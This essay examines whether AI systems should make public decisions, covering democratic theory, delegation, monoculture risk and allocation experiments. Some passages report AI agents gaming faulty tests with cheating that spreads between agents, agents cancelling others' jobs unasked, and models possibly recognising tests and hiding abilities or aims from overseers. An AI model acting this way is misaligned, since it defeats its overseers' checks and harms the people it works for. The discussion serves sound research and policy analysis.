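Many people take pride in such decisions and feel ashamed of their country's crimes, so the idea isn't strange. It is harder to say how much welfare would be worth giving up for it.

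The abolition of slavery suggests a limit to how much a people's moral achievements can count in favor of self-rule. The British Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. If a wiser ruler had imposed abolition in 1783, Britain would have had less to be proud of, but enslaved people would have been free fifty years earlier. Nobody could have justified the delay to them by pointing to Britain's moral record. Much of the harm from waiting can fall on people other than the citizens who get credit for the decision.

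As a rough estimate for the ambulance example, suppose each of the region's five million residents would pay $50 a year to keep the decision in human hands. That comes to $250 million, or 25 lives at $10 million each, but the committee's rule leads to 100 more deaths. Letting people die to preserve the chance of moral achievement would also be a poor achievement. If the committee's rule led to only 5 more deaths, or if the decision were about parks, the value of deciding together might be enough to justify leaving it to humans.

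Donahue's objection also requires only an adequate opportunity. A people could let software decide where to station ambulances and still decide for itself about war, punishment and refugees. It would lose much more by handing over those decisions too. So his argument is stronger against an AI that sets a society's goals than against one that carries them out.

### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy as a form of public equality. He argues that institutions should treat people as equals in a way that people can see. This is difficult because people disagree about what is fair and tend to favour their own interests, but giving everyone an equal say is a visible way to do it. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) argues that people should obey democratic laws because everyone had an equal say in making them, so someone who disobeys fails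 to respect the others as equals.

Lechterman's reply, that an algocrat need not place any citizen above another, applies here too. Estlund similarly argues that replacing elections with coin tosses would be perfectly fair, because all would have an equal chance, "since no one has any". He concludes that fairness alone can't explain why democracy matters. In a later paper, he also doubts that democracy can prevent people from being ruled against their will, and extends the point to theories that rely on equal power or a right against social hierarchy.

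Christiano's version requires equality that people can recognise, which gives it an answer that simpler versions lack. A grain farmer can see that her vote counts once, like everyone else's. She can't easily see whether the software gives her livelihood the same weight as an orchard owner's. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people might be unable to judge this at all if their ruler were far more capable than they are. Publishing the weights would help a good deal, but whoever chose them would still have had a say that the farmer lacked, unless she took part in the choice.

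### Comparing software with actual democracies

One vote hardly ever decides anything, so citizens today govern themselves less than these arguments can suggest. Suppose a million other people vote on a proposal, and its support among them is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. There are about 100,000 possible totals in that range and only one is a tie, so an extra vote has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive. The chance is much smaller in a less close race.

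Majorities don't reliably get what they want either. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) argues that large majorities routinely fail to move policy. Moore's *Is Your Vote Losing Value?* calls electoral democracy, even at its best, a very imperfect mechanism for government by the people, and notes that many voters routinely use their vote to express an identity or a belief. Wealthy donors and lobbyists have influence that most citizens lack, and unelected judges, regulators and central bankers make many important decisions. Software that takes over a decision might therefore be replacing a lobbyist's influence over an official rather than citizens' direct say.

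If money buys influence, citizens already lack an equal say, which weakens the argument from equality most. A system with public, equal weights might treat them more equally. Poor citizens in a democracy can still organise and vote for reform, which an algorithmic government need not allow. That is a good reason to improve democracy, but it doesn't justify accepting large losses to keep democracy as it is. Large enough gains could therefore outweigh the concern for equality.

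Donahue's argument holds up a little better, since people can achieve something together even if no single vote was decisive. But if majorities rarely change policy, many of their country's achievements aren't really theirs. His argument is also only one consideration to weigh against others, and probably a modest one wherever lives are at stake.

Few citizens understand how their tax office or central bank makes decisions even now, which somewhat weakens the argument from opacity. Danaher doesn't think this excuses further opacity, and he warns that data mining could widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But he accepts that a loss of understanding has to be weighed against better outcomes and fairer treatment, so his argument doesn't rule out algocracy. The objection is much stronger when opacity leads to a violation of rights, and a court may then strike down a system even if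 it catches a lot of fraud.

Estlund's argument looks more like an absolute bar to algorithmic rule. A ruler has no authority without a justification that qualified views can accept, however good the results. Bad governments don't refute him, because a moral standard can be right even when people fail to meet it. But some existing governments may fail his test too. An algorithm with a good enough record could overcome the bar for tasks with agreed goals, such as preventing floods. The bar would remain for decisions about the goals themselves, unless Mulligan is right that no government passes the test.

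The objection about domination holds up best when algorithmic rule is compared with human government. Voters acting together can remove a government, and often do, though no single voter can. Legislatures can usually take back the powers they give to regulators and central banks. Rich donors may well dominate other citizens, which is wrong for the same reason under Pettit's theory, but a ruler that nobody could remove would not solve that problem.

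Even so, Sparrow doesn't treat freedom from domination as absolute. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Preventing human extinction might be one. Saving 100 lives a year almost certainly wouldn't justify it, because the region could save them with a system it can still switch off. Keeping the switch has a drawback if voters would use it in a panic, and governments give central banks some independence partly because of a similar risk. But the banks can still be overruled, and a defender of permanent AI rule would have to show why software needs more protection.

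## The case for several institutions and limited delegation

Supporters of the third position accept many algorithmic decisions, including some that no person reviews individually, but they oppose a single decider and any decider that people can't dismiss. They might want software to run the valley's flood gates, for example, but object to handing every gate in the country irreversibly to one program. They favour institutional pluralism, the division of decisions among several independent bodies that can differ from, check and learn from one another.

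### Experiments and small steps

Mill, who wanted extra votes for educated people, also argued in *On Liberty* (1859) for "experiments in living". He thought that since nobody knows the best way to live, people should try different ways and see how they turn out. He ended the book by warning against a civil service that recruited all the ablest people in the country, even if it ran everything well. He thought nobody outside it would be competent to criticise it, and its officials would eventually sink into routine. He recommended "the greatest dissemination of power consistent with efficiency", but with information centralised as much as possible. On this view, a national water office should collect and publish every valley's results but leave the decisions to the valleys.

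A hypothetical example shows how much trying different rules can help. Nine valleys need new water rules, and any new rule is equally likely to save any share of the water from 0 to 20 per cent. If a ministry picks one rule for all nine, it can expect to save 10 per cent. If each valley tries a different rule, the average saving in the first year is also 10 per cent, but the best rule should save about 18 per cent, and the other eight valleys can then copy it. (The expected best of *n* such draws is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the range.) An AI system that could pick a rule saving 15 per cent from the start would save 5 points more than the trials in the first year and 3 points less in every later year, so the trials' total savings would overtake the AI system's during the third year. This assumes that the valleys are similar enough to copy one another and that they measure their results honestly.

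A single system could run the nine trials itself, but it would also score them. If its objective left out something farmers cared about, all nine scores would leave it out too.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a related reason for caution in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than ask, as Plato did, who should rule. His answer included "piecemeal" reform, which changes one thing at a time on a small scale, so that people can see what the change did and undo it. Someone who redesigns a whole society at once can't tell which change caused a problem. By Popper's reasoning, an AI system's excellent record would not be enough, and people would also need to know what happens when it goes wrong.

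### Many centres of decision

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied such arrangements in practice. She called a system polycentric if it has many decision-making centres of different sizes that act independently but under some common rules. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small suburban police departments in the United States, she and her colleagues compared these departments with large city forces serving similar neighbourhoods. Ostrom found that the right size depended on the task. Small departments generally did as well or better at services such as patrol, while crime laboratories benefited from scale.

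Ostrom later studied common-pool resources, which are shared stocks, such as fisheries or irrigation systems, that overuse can exhaust. Many economists assumed that only private ownership or state control could protect them, but Ostrom documented communities that had managed for centuries with neither. The irrigators of Valencia in Spain, for example, elect the officials who run their canals and settle disputes in a weekly water court. In the arrangements that lasted, users could usually change the rules, the monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. Ostrom also described fisheries where the users failed to agree and overfished. Most of her successful cases involved fairly small groups whose members expected to deal with one another for years, so they are weaker evidence about whole nations, where most people are strangers.

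Rost draws on Ostrom for the claim that varied, overlapping institutions are less likely to fail at the same time. Probability theory supports this only if the institutions are independent.

### One error, repeated everywhere

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. If all five use the same system, the chance is 20 per cent, which is 625 times as high.

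Most real cases fall somewhere between. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the five in effect make one common judgement, perhaps because they bought the same data. In the rest they judge separately. The chance that all five reject her is then 0.2*s* + 0.00032(1 − *s*):

| Share of cases judged in common | Chance that all five reject | Suitable people shut out, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00032 | 320 |
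| One in ten | 0.0203 | 20,300 |
| Half | 0.1002 | 100,200 |
| All | 0.2 | 200,000 |

Even a one-tenth overlap removes most of the protection. The total number of mistakes is the same in every row, because an applicant who tries all five lenders gets one wrongful rejection on average. The rows differ in how much the mistakes fall on the same people.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for widespread reliance on the same system. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that a group of employers can make worse hires overall after adopting one shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. After the first employer hires the top candidate, a second employer using its own judgement brings new information about the remaining candidates, while one using the same algorithm just takes the next name on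 the list. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that one employer's arbitrary rejection may not wrong anybody, but that the same rejection across a whole sector can close it to a person for no good reason.

Buying models from different companies only partly protects institutions from making the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

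Independent decisions don't always help the applicant. Where one approval is enough, as with loans, five independent lenders give every applicant five chances, including a fraudster. But a builder who needs five permits, each with an 80 per cent chance of approval, has a 33 per cent chance of getting them all if the offices decide independently (0.8⁵), compared with 80 per cent if one system decides for all five.

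Many public bodies have no rivals. People can't choose their tax office, for example, so their protection against its mistakes has to come from appeals. If an office wrongly refuses 20 per cent of good claims and an independent panel misses a fifth of those mistakes, 4 per cent of good claimants end up with nothing. If the panel relies on the office's software, it could miss all of them, and the figure would stay at 20 per cent. Automated benefits systems have made such mistakes before, wrongly refusing or penalising very large numbers of people.

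### Where division does worse

Dividing authority among several institutions has drawbacks. Nine water authorities need nine boards and nine sets of engineers, and if they draw from the same river, the one furthest upstream can take more than its fair share. AI systems might also remove the old reasons for dividing authority, since one system can handle far more cases than any human office.

There is now experimental evidence on this. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, meaning one AI agent that serves everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and groups making a joint order or booking. In each setting there was too little of something to satisfy everybody.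 The coordinator produced better group outcomes in all four, even when the separate agents could message one another. These are the results for one model, Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, when facts arrived over several calls (urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 85% | 70% |

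In the joint orders, the coordinator honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. Many agents in large teams did nothing. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents sharing the computing budget, 82 per cent took some action in teams of four, but only 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order nearly always received the request, but often ordered before reading it.

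This is good evidence that somebody has to coordinate when people draw on one limited stock, but weaker evidence for a single ruler. Paliskara and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a good outcome, whereas people in the valley argue about that. They also didn't test what happens when a coordinator has the wrong goal, and a bad coordinator would fail everyone at once.

The gap also closed, or reversed, when the teams had some structure. Claude teams of four and eight beat the coordinator on the computing budget once a lead agent ranked the jobs by value, even though each person still had a separate agent. At the clinic, three common instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success across all scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. This is quite close to Ostrom's recommendation of local decisions under a few common rules. Even with a lead, though,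 teams of sixteen did not match the coordinator, and perhaps nobody will appoint one where agents meet by chance.

In political theory, the principle of subsidiarity puts each power at the lowest level that can use it effectively. Under this principle, one body would set each valley's share of the river, because the amount one valley takes affects everyone downstream. Each valley could then decide which crops to water.

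### Copies that think alike

An authority might seek the benefits of pluralism by having five copies of one system vote. This protects it from random errors, but not from a mistake that all five tend to make.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how copies can fail even when each acts sensibly. Nine agents each chose between two services. In one round, the first could complete six jobs and the second could complete two, so the best possible total was eight. The agents had the same instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. In one version, all of them learned that the first service had just succeeded. When all nine chose it, they completed only six jobs and left the second service idle. If each had chosen the first service with a probability of 81 per cent, the expected total would have been 7.29.

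Agents can also start out different and become alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents had to solve programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

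In one experiment, only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. But 94 per cent cheated once they could see that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. After one round 11 per cent of the others were cheating, and three rounds later 30 per cent were. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, the rate was 44 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. A ministry would therefore be badly wrong to count the 256 agents as independent opinions.

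In the same experiments, cheating reached only 12 per cent instead of 30 when planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that a mixture of models could slow the spread. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more than a GPT model did, so no single brand can be relied on to be honest. The experiments used only programming problems with a single flaw, and the results may not carry over to decisions about tax audits or water.

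Public bodies would have to work to keep their judgments independent. Separate agencies would need different models and data where possible, and an appeal panel should reach its own view before it sees the first office's answer. This independence conflicts somewhat with learning from one another, since agencies that see all of each other's decisions can copy mistakes as easily as successes. A reasonable compromise is for agencies to publish results after each trial rather than share every decision as it happens.

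### Conditions for handing over a decision

Legislatures have delegated to more expert bodies for well over a century. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in administrative law, the law that controls government agencies. He writes about using AI to govern AI, but the same problem arises with a water authority. An expert agency may drift from its purpose, and the politicians and judges who oversee it may not understand its work well enough to notice.

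A delegation should start with a stated purpose. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. An instruction to "manage the water well" would leave the choice of goal to the software. A court could check whether the software had followed a more specific instruction, such as "Keep the towns supplied, then minimise the farms' losses, and never give a farm less than half its request".

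The agency must also give its real reasons, not plausible ones it thought of later. This condition is difficult for AI to meet because a language model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer, so for now it is only partial evidence of why the model decided something. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, might one day let people verify a model's reasons better than they can verify a human official's.

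Review lets someone outside the agency reverse a decision. Judges often can't tell whether the agency got the science right, but they can check whether it considered the evidence, answered objections and followed its procedures. Public comments help because people affected by a rule may know things the agency doesn't. US judges used to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. During deliberations in the 1984 case that established this practice, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024.

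Procedures like these can also accumulate and slow agencies down. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo describes a revision of the US standard for fine-particle pollution that took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems to a set standard, and that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. An update that materially changes how a system works would count as amending the rule. So if a new version of the water software treated orchards differently, the farmers would get notice and a chance to object before it took effect.

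Finally, someone must be able to take the delegated power back. An expiry date makes this easier, because those who want to continue the delegation must then justify it. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Modern emergency powers have more often outlasted the emergency. The powers of a successful AI system could expand in similar ways if legislators keep handing it new tasks because it did the old ones well, or let it exceed its mandate in a crisis and approve this afterwards.

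It also matters who can revoke delegated power. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ended Congress's ninety-year-old power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The ruling improves accountability by making it clearer whom voters should blame. But agencies are poor checks on a person who can dismiss their heads at will, and five AI systems under one minister would be poor checks on that minister for the same reason.

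### What independent central banks achieved

Central banks, which choose interest rates to meet a goal that politicians set, are the best-known example of limited delegation to experts. Elected politicians are kept out of the choice mainly because elections give them a reason to cut rates, not because they are less intelligent. Lower rates can raise employment for a while, because wages lag behind prices, but workers learn to expect the inflation. If they expect 6 per cent, they bargain for 6 per cent more pay, and a government that then delivers 6 per cent gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A bank that doesn't face elections can promise 2 per cent more credibly, so the country may get lower inflation without losing jobs.

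The early evidence fitted this well. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich democracies between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation on average, and about the same growth and unemployment as the others. But the comparison doesn't prove that independence caused the lower inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups hate inflation tend to get both an independent bank and low inflation. In developing countries, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence did not predict low inflation, while frequent replacement of the bank's governor was associated with high inflation.

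More recent experience is mixed. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for low interest rates, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022, as supporters of independence would predict. But in 2021 the US, British and euro-area central banks all judged that rising inflation would soon pass. Inflation then exceeded 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Britain and the euro area. Supply shocks caused much of this, and better forecasts wouldn't have prevented all of it. The three banks were legally separate but made much the same mistake, probably in part because their economists use similar models and read the same research.

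On balance, central bank independence probably helped somewhat, at least where governments respected it. It also has advantages that many delegations to AI would lack. Anyone can look up the inflation rate. Legislators, with the help of their own economists, can question the governor about it, and governments can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. The former British central banker Paul Tucker, whose work Rost cites, accepts this kind of delegation only with a clear mandate, explicit limits on its scope, and transparency.

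### Choices about who loses

Supporters of limited delegation usually reserve some decisions for politics. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call these a "non-delegable core". Their claim is about who must answer for decisions that exercise public authority, so it would hold even if the algorithm's output were excellent. They also recognise that refusing to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives fails the public.

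One reason to reserve such choices is that a good record can't show which values are right. Another is that people who lose a political decision can try again. If the grain farmers lose a vote on priorities this year, they can find allies among the orchard owners before the next one. If a program's objective puts them at a disadvantage, they may not even know that anyone made a choice.

The line between technical and political choices is blurry. A rise in interest rates is a technical step towards an agreed target, but it hurts people with large mortgages and helps people with savings. If every choice with winners and losers had to go to a legislature, it could delegate nothing. A workable test is whether the options differ mainly in how much is lost or in who loses it. Software can choose between two irrigation gate schedules if one wastes less water and leaves everyone's share about the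 same. But an elected board should decide whether to cut water to all farms equally or only to grain farms, using the software's estimates of the losses from each option. A legislature will still have to settle some borderline cases, and revisit them when a supposedly technical choice keeps hurting the same people.

### Keeping people who can do the work

The power to revoke an algorithm's authority does little good if nobody can take over its work, as when switching it off in August would kill the crops. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar built a model that shows how a society could lose the ability to take over without anyone intending it. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises the model.

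Good decisions in the model need general knowledge, such as how rivers behave in a drought, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as which canals in a particular valley leak. People usually learn both at once, and what they learn adds to the general knowledge that everyone uses. An AI system that gives good advice about the case at hand removes much of the reason to learn. Each person who stops learning loses little, but general knowledge shrinks because the world keeps changing and old knowledge goes out of date. Once general knowledge falls below a certain threshold, learning becomes less worthwhile, which reduces knowledge further. In this model, moderately accurate AI leaves people better off, while very accurate AI can leave them worse off in the long run.

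The researchers suggest a drastic remedy, a temporary moratorium on such systems to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Deliberately giving people worse advice would be hard to defend in a hospital. The result also comes from a theoretical model about decision-makers in general, and the evidence that MIT cites, such as declining activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, is only suggestive. The model is less persuasive if AI adds a lot to public knowledge, as it has recently done in mathematics. But new knowledge doesn't solve the problem of revocation unless some people know how to use it.

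Mandatory training looks more practical, and in the model it prevents a complete collapse. Suppose engineers run the water system by hand for two weeks a year and use 10 per cent more water than the software would. The extra water is about 0.4 per cent of the year's supply, which seems a small loss for being able to switch the software off. The engineers would have to practise in dry weeks as well as easy ones, because they would be needed in August. For some tasks, manual operation may become so much worse than the software that nobody would choose it, and the authority would then need a second AI system from another supplier.

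### Overseers who understand less

All these safeguards depend on people who can tell when something has gone wrong. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed rough "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in broadly similar ways and can follow one another's reasoning. This assumption has been so safe that hardly anyone stated it. Citizens may not know much about monetary policy, for example, but some can learn it and explain it to the rest.

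Central banks illustrate Rost's argument. If a bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are poor, the government can appoint a new governor. Each check can work when another fails, but all of them depend on someone outside the bank who can judge its performance. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they could not assess its explanations, judge its answers or know when to replace it.

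Safeguards can share errors too. If three checks each independently miss a serious fault one time in five, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all depend on the same understanding and it is missing, all three could miss the fault 20 per cent of the time or more.

Rost considers judging such a system only by its results the most promising route, but points out that a far more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. It might also be the only one able to determine whether those measures still tracked what people cared about, in which case its overseers would need its help to evaluate it.

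The argument is convincing for an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and has a broad mandate, but it is much weaker for narrow tasks. Farmers can see whether their fields are under water without following the flood software's reasoning. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and allows that the analysis might change if several systems with different objectives checked one another. But they would help only if they made different errors, and agents that copy one another's cheating would be poor checks on one another.

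A government also can't find out whether a system has the right aims just by asking its developer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims that its developers or users didn't intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

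Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one attempt to make the case in full. The company, which develops the Claude models, rests its argument on eight main claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all situations. One limitation the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would weaken several of the claims at once, because a model that knew it was being tested could hide both its abilities and its aims.

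Outside checks on such arguments are still incomplete. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this one in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of the conclusions. The reviewers expect later reviews to have different terms. Still, reviewers who see only a developer's account can check the argument more easily than the evidence behind it.

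Anthropic also notes that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so an assessment of one version may not hold for the next. A government could make each approval lapse when the developer replaces the model. It could also rely on limits that work whatever the system's goals, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the flood gates from releasing more water than the channel can carry.

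## Do algorithms allocate resources better than people?

How much people lose by making decisions themselves depends on how much better algorithms would decide. The evidence on this is patchy. Some of the best studies compare algorithms with a lottery or a fixed formula rather than with a person, and others measure how well algorithms predict, which is only part of deciding.

### A planner for a shared pool

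*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an AI planner in a game about a common-pool resource. Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units. Each round, the planner hands out units, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can never hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool is empty. The group does best by keeping the pool full, but each player earns more in the short run by returning nothing.

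The researchers first wrote some simple rules for the planner. If the pool holds *R* units, player *i* returned *c*ᵢ last round, and everyone together returned *C*, the player receives

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/*C*

The number *w* sets the mixture. At *w* = 1 everyone gets the same, and at *w* = 0 people receive units in proportion to what they returned. Suppose the players returned 20, 10, 10 and 0 units, and the planner now has 200 to hand out:

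| Units returned last round | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In a real game the pool would be much smaller by then, because these rules hand out everything and returns of 40 units grow to only 56. The proportional shares would be 28, 14, 14 and 0. To keep the pool full, the players have to return five-sevenths of what they receive, or about 143 of every 200 units.

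The equal rule gives free riders as much as anyone else, and the pool usually collapses. The proportional rule is too harsh, because a player who returns nothing receives nothing, and therefore has nothing to return in the next round and can never rejoin the game.

To train the AI planner, the researchers recorded several hundred games played by other people under various mixtures, and built neural networks that imitated those players. The planner then practised on the simulated players using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a score, in this case the total that all the players kept over the whole game.

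The first test on people involved 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each of the three rules and 40 under the AI planner. Groups under the planner earned about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule, the best of the three. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

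The pool lasted all 40 rounds in 5 per cent of games under the equal rule, 30 per cent under the mixed rule, 60 per cent under the proportional rule and 65 per cent under the planner. The planner hardly improved on the proportional rule at sustaining the pool, but it kept all four players active more often. All four were still active at the end of more than half of the planner games in which the pool lasted, and at the end of none of the proportional games.

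The planner managed this by sharing roughly equally when the pool was full and favouring generous players when it ran low. The planner often cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

### A simple rule that did about as well

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people living under it, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that behaved similarly. They kept the original mixture but made *w* depend on the size of the pool, with *w* = (*R*/200)²². When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets the same amount. The equal part falls to about a third at 190 units and a tenth at 180, so the rule stays close to proportional until the pool has almost recovered.

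In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI planner, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the planner on data from 453 more groups. Players earned somewhat more under the retrained planner than under the formula, but again with more inequality. They judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

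That preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers told players how the formula worked but told those under the AI planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some players may have preferred the formula because it was explained to them. Still, players liked the formula better even though their total earnings, which the planner was designed to maximise, were slightly higher under the planner.

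No person ran the pool in these experiments. The planner beat three formulas that the researchers had written in advance and roughly tied with a fourth that they wrote after studying the planner. It was therefore most useful in helping people find a good rule, which they could adopt without deferring to the system, much as the ambulance committee could adopt the software's rule and keep its authority.

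The players also could not talk to one another, vote, or make their own rules. Koster and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which communication, or a vote on whether to exclude free riders, increased cooperation. Ostrom's irrigators relied on arrangements like these. The experiments compare central planners with one another, so they don't show how any of them would do against a group that governs itself.

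In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from game to game under the AI planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's success was not just a result of players' inexperience with it.

### From one pool to a network

The original game has four players sharing a single pool, whereas people in an economy belong to many overlapping groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to networks. Each individual has a pool, shares it with their neighbours, and chooses whether to contribute to all the pools within reach. Anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute, which creates a poverty trap like the one in the original game.

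Of the two familiar rules, equal sharing drove cooperation to nearly zero, while proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have very many connections, a trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues also reduced the planner to simpler rules. The rule for unequal networks allocates resources according to how many connections people have. It protects those at the edge from the poverty trap, rewards contributions in the middle, and stops resources from piling up at the best-connected points. This rule performed almost as well as the trained planner and held up better when the researchers changed the network or the settings.

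But the network study had no human players. Its simulated individuals switch strategies according to a fixed formula based on payoffs, whereas Koster and colleagues at least checked their simulated players against real ones. The network study adds evidence that a planner can discover rules simple enough to publish, but it gives little indication of how people would respond to them.

### Kidneys and electricity

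Outside the laboratory, algorithms have for years allocated some important things, such as donated kidneys, with little controversy. In kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Suppose patient-donor pair A could swap with B, B with C, and C with D. A coordinator who arranges the swap between B and C gets two transplants and leaves A and D without a match. Swapping A with B and C with D gives four transplants.

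A coordinator can match four pairs without a computer, but 200 pairs have about 2.6 million conceivable three-way swaps, and the coordinator has to pick a set that uses nobody twice. National programmes therefore use software that finds the largest set of transplants, or the best set under a points system chosen by people, which may give extra weight to children or patients who are hard to match.

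This software searches for the best combination using mathematics from the 1950s. It doesn't learn from past cases, so it isn't AI in the sense most people now have in mind. It depends on people to send it cases. In 2019 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that American hospitals arranged most of these transplants themselves instead of using the national platforms. They estimated that fixing this and related failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. Hospitals needed a reason to enter their patients into the existing algorithms more than they needed a better algorithm.

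Similarly, electricity grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and they use software to choose which power stations run. An invented example illustrates the savings. A region needs 900 megawatts and has three stations, which can produce 500 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, 300 at $40, and 400 at $70. Running every station at three-quarters of its capacity costs $37,500 an hour, while running the cheapest first costs $29,000.

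An engineer could do that sum on paper, but real operators must also avoid overloading thousands of power lines and allow for stations that take hours to start. Many of them redo the full calculation every five minutes, which no committee could do by discussion.

The economist Steve Cicala studied the American regions that moved to market-based dispatch between 1999 and 2012. Local utilities had mostly run their own power stations, and the new system ranked stations across much larger areas. Cicala estimated that the change cut production costs by about $3 billion a year. The software produced some of these savings, but so did larger trading areas and the companies' incentives, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

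Software for dispatching electricity also has a narrow objective, which is to find the cheapest way to run the power stations available at the time. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power stations and gas supplies failed and millions of people lost electricity. Dispatch software can't determine how much Texans should have spent, years earlier, on preparing for a rare storm.

### Who comes back to court

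Bail is a harder case. After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm in 2018. They used data on several years of arrests in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court.

The researchers' first difficulty was that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges jail people for good reasons that are not recorded, such as how defendants behave in court, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by those who were jailed. The researchers partly solved this by comparing judges who saw similar cases but differed in leniency. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm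 choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because all of these defendants had been released, the researchers knew which of them had returned to court.

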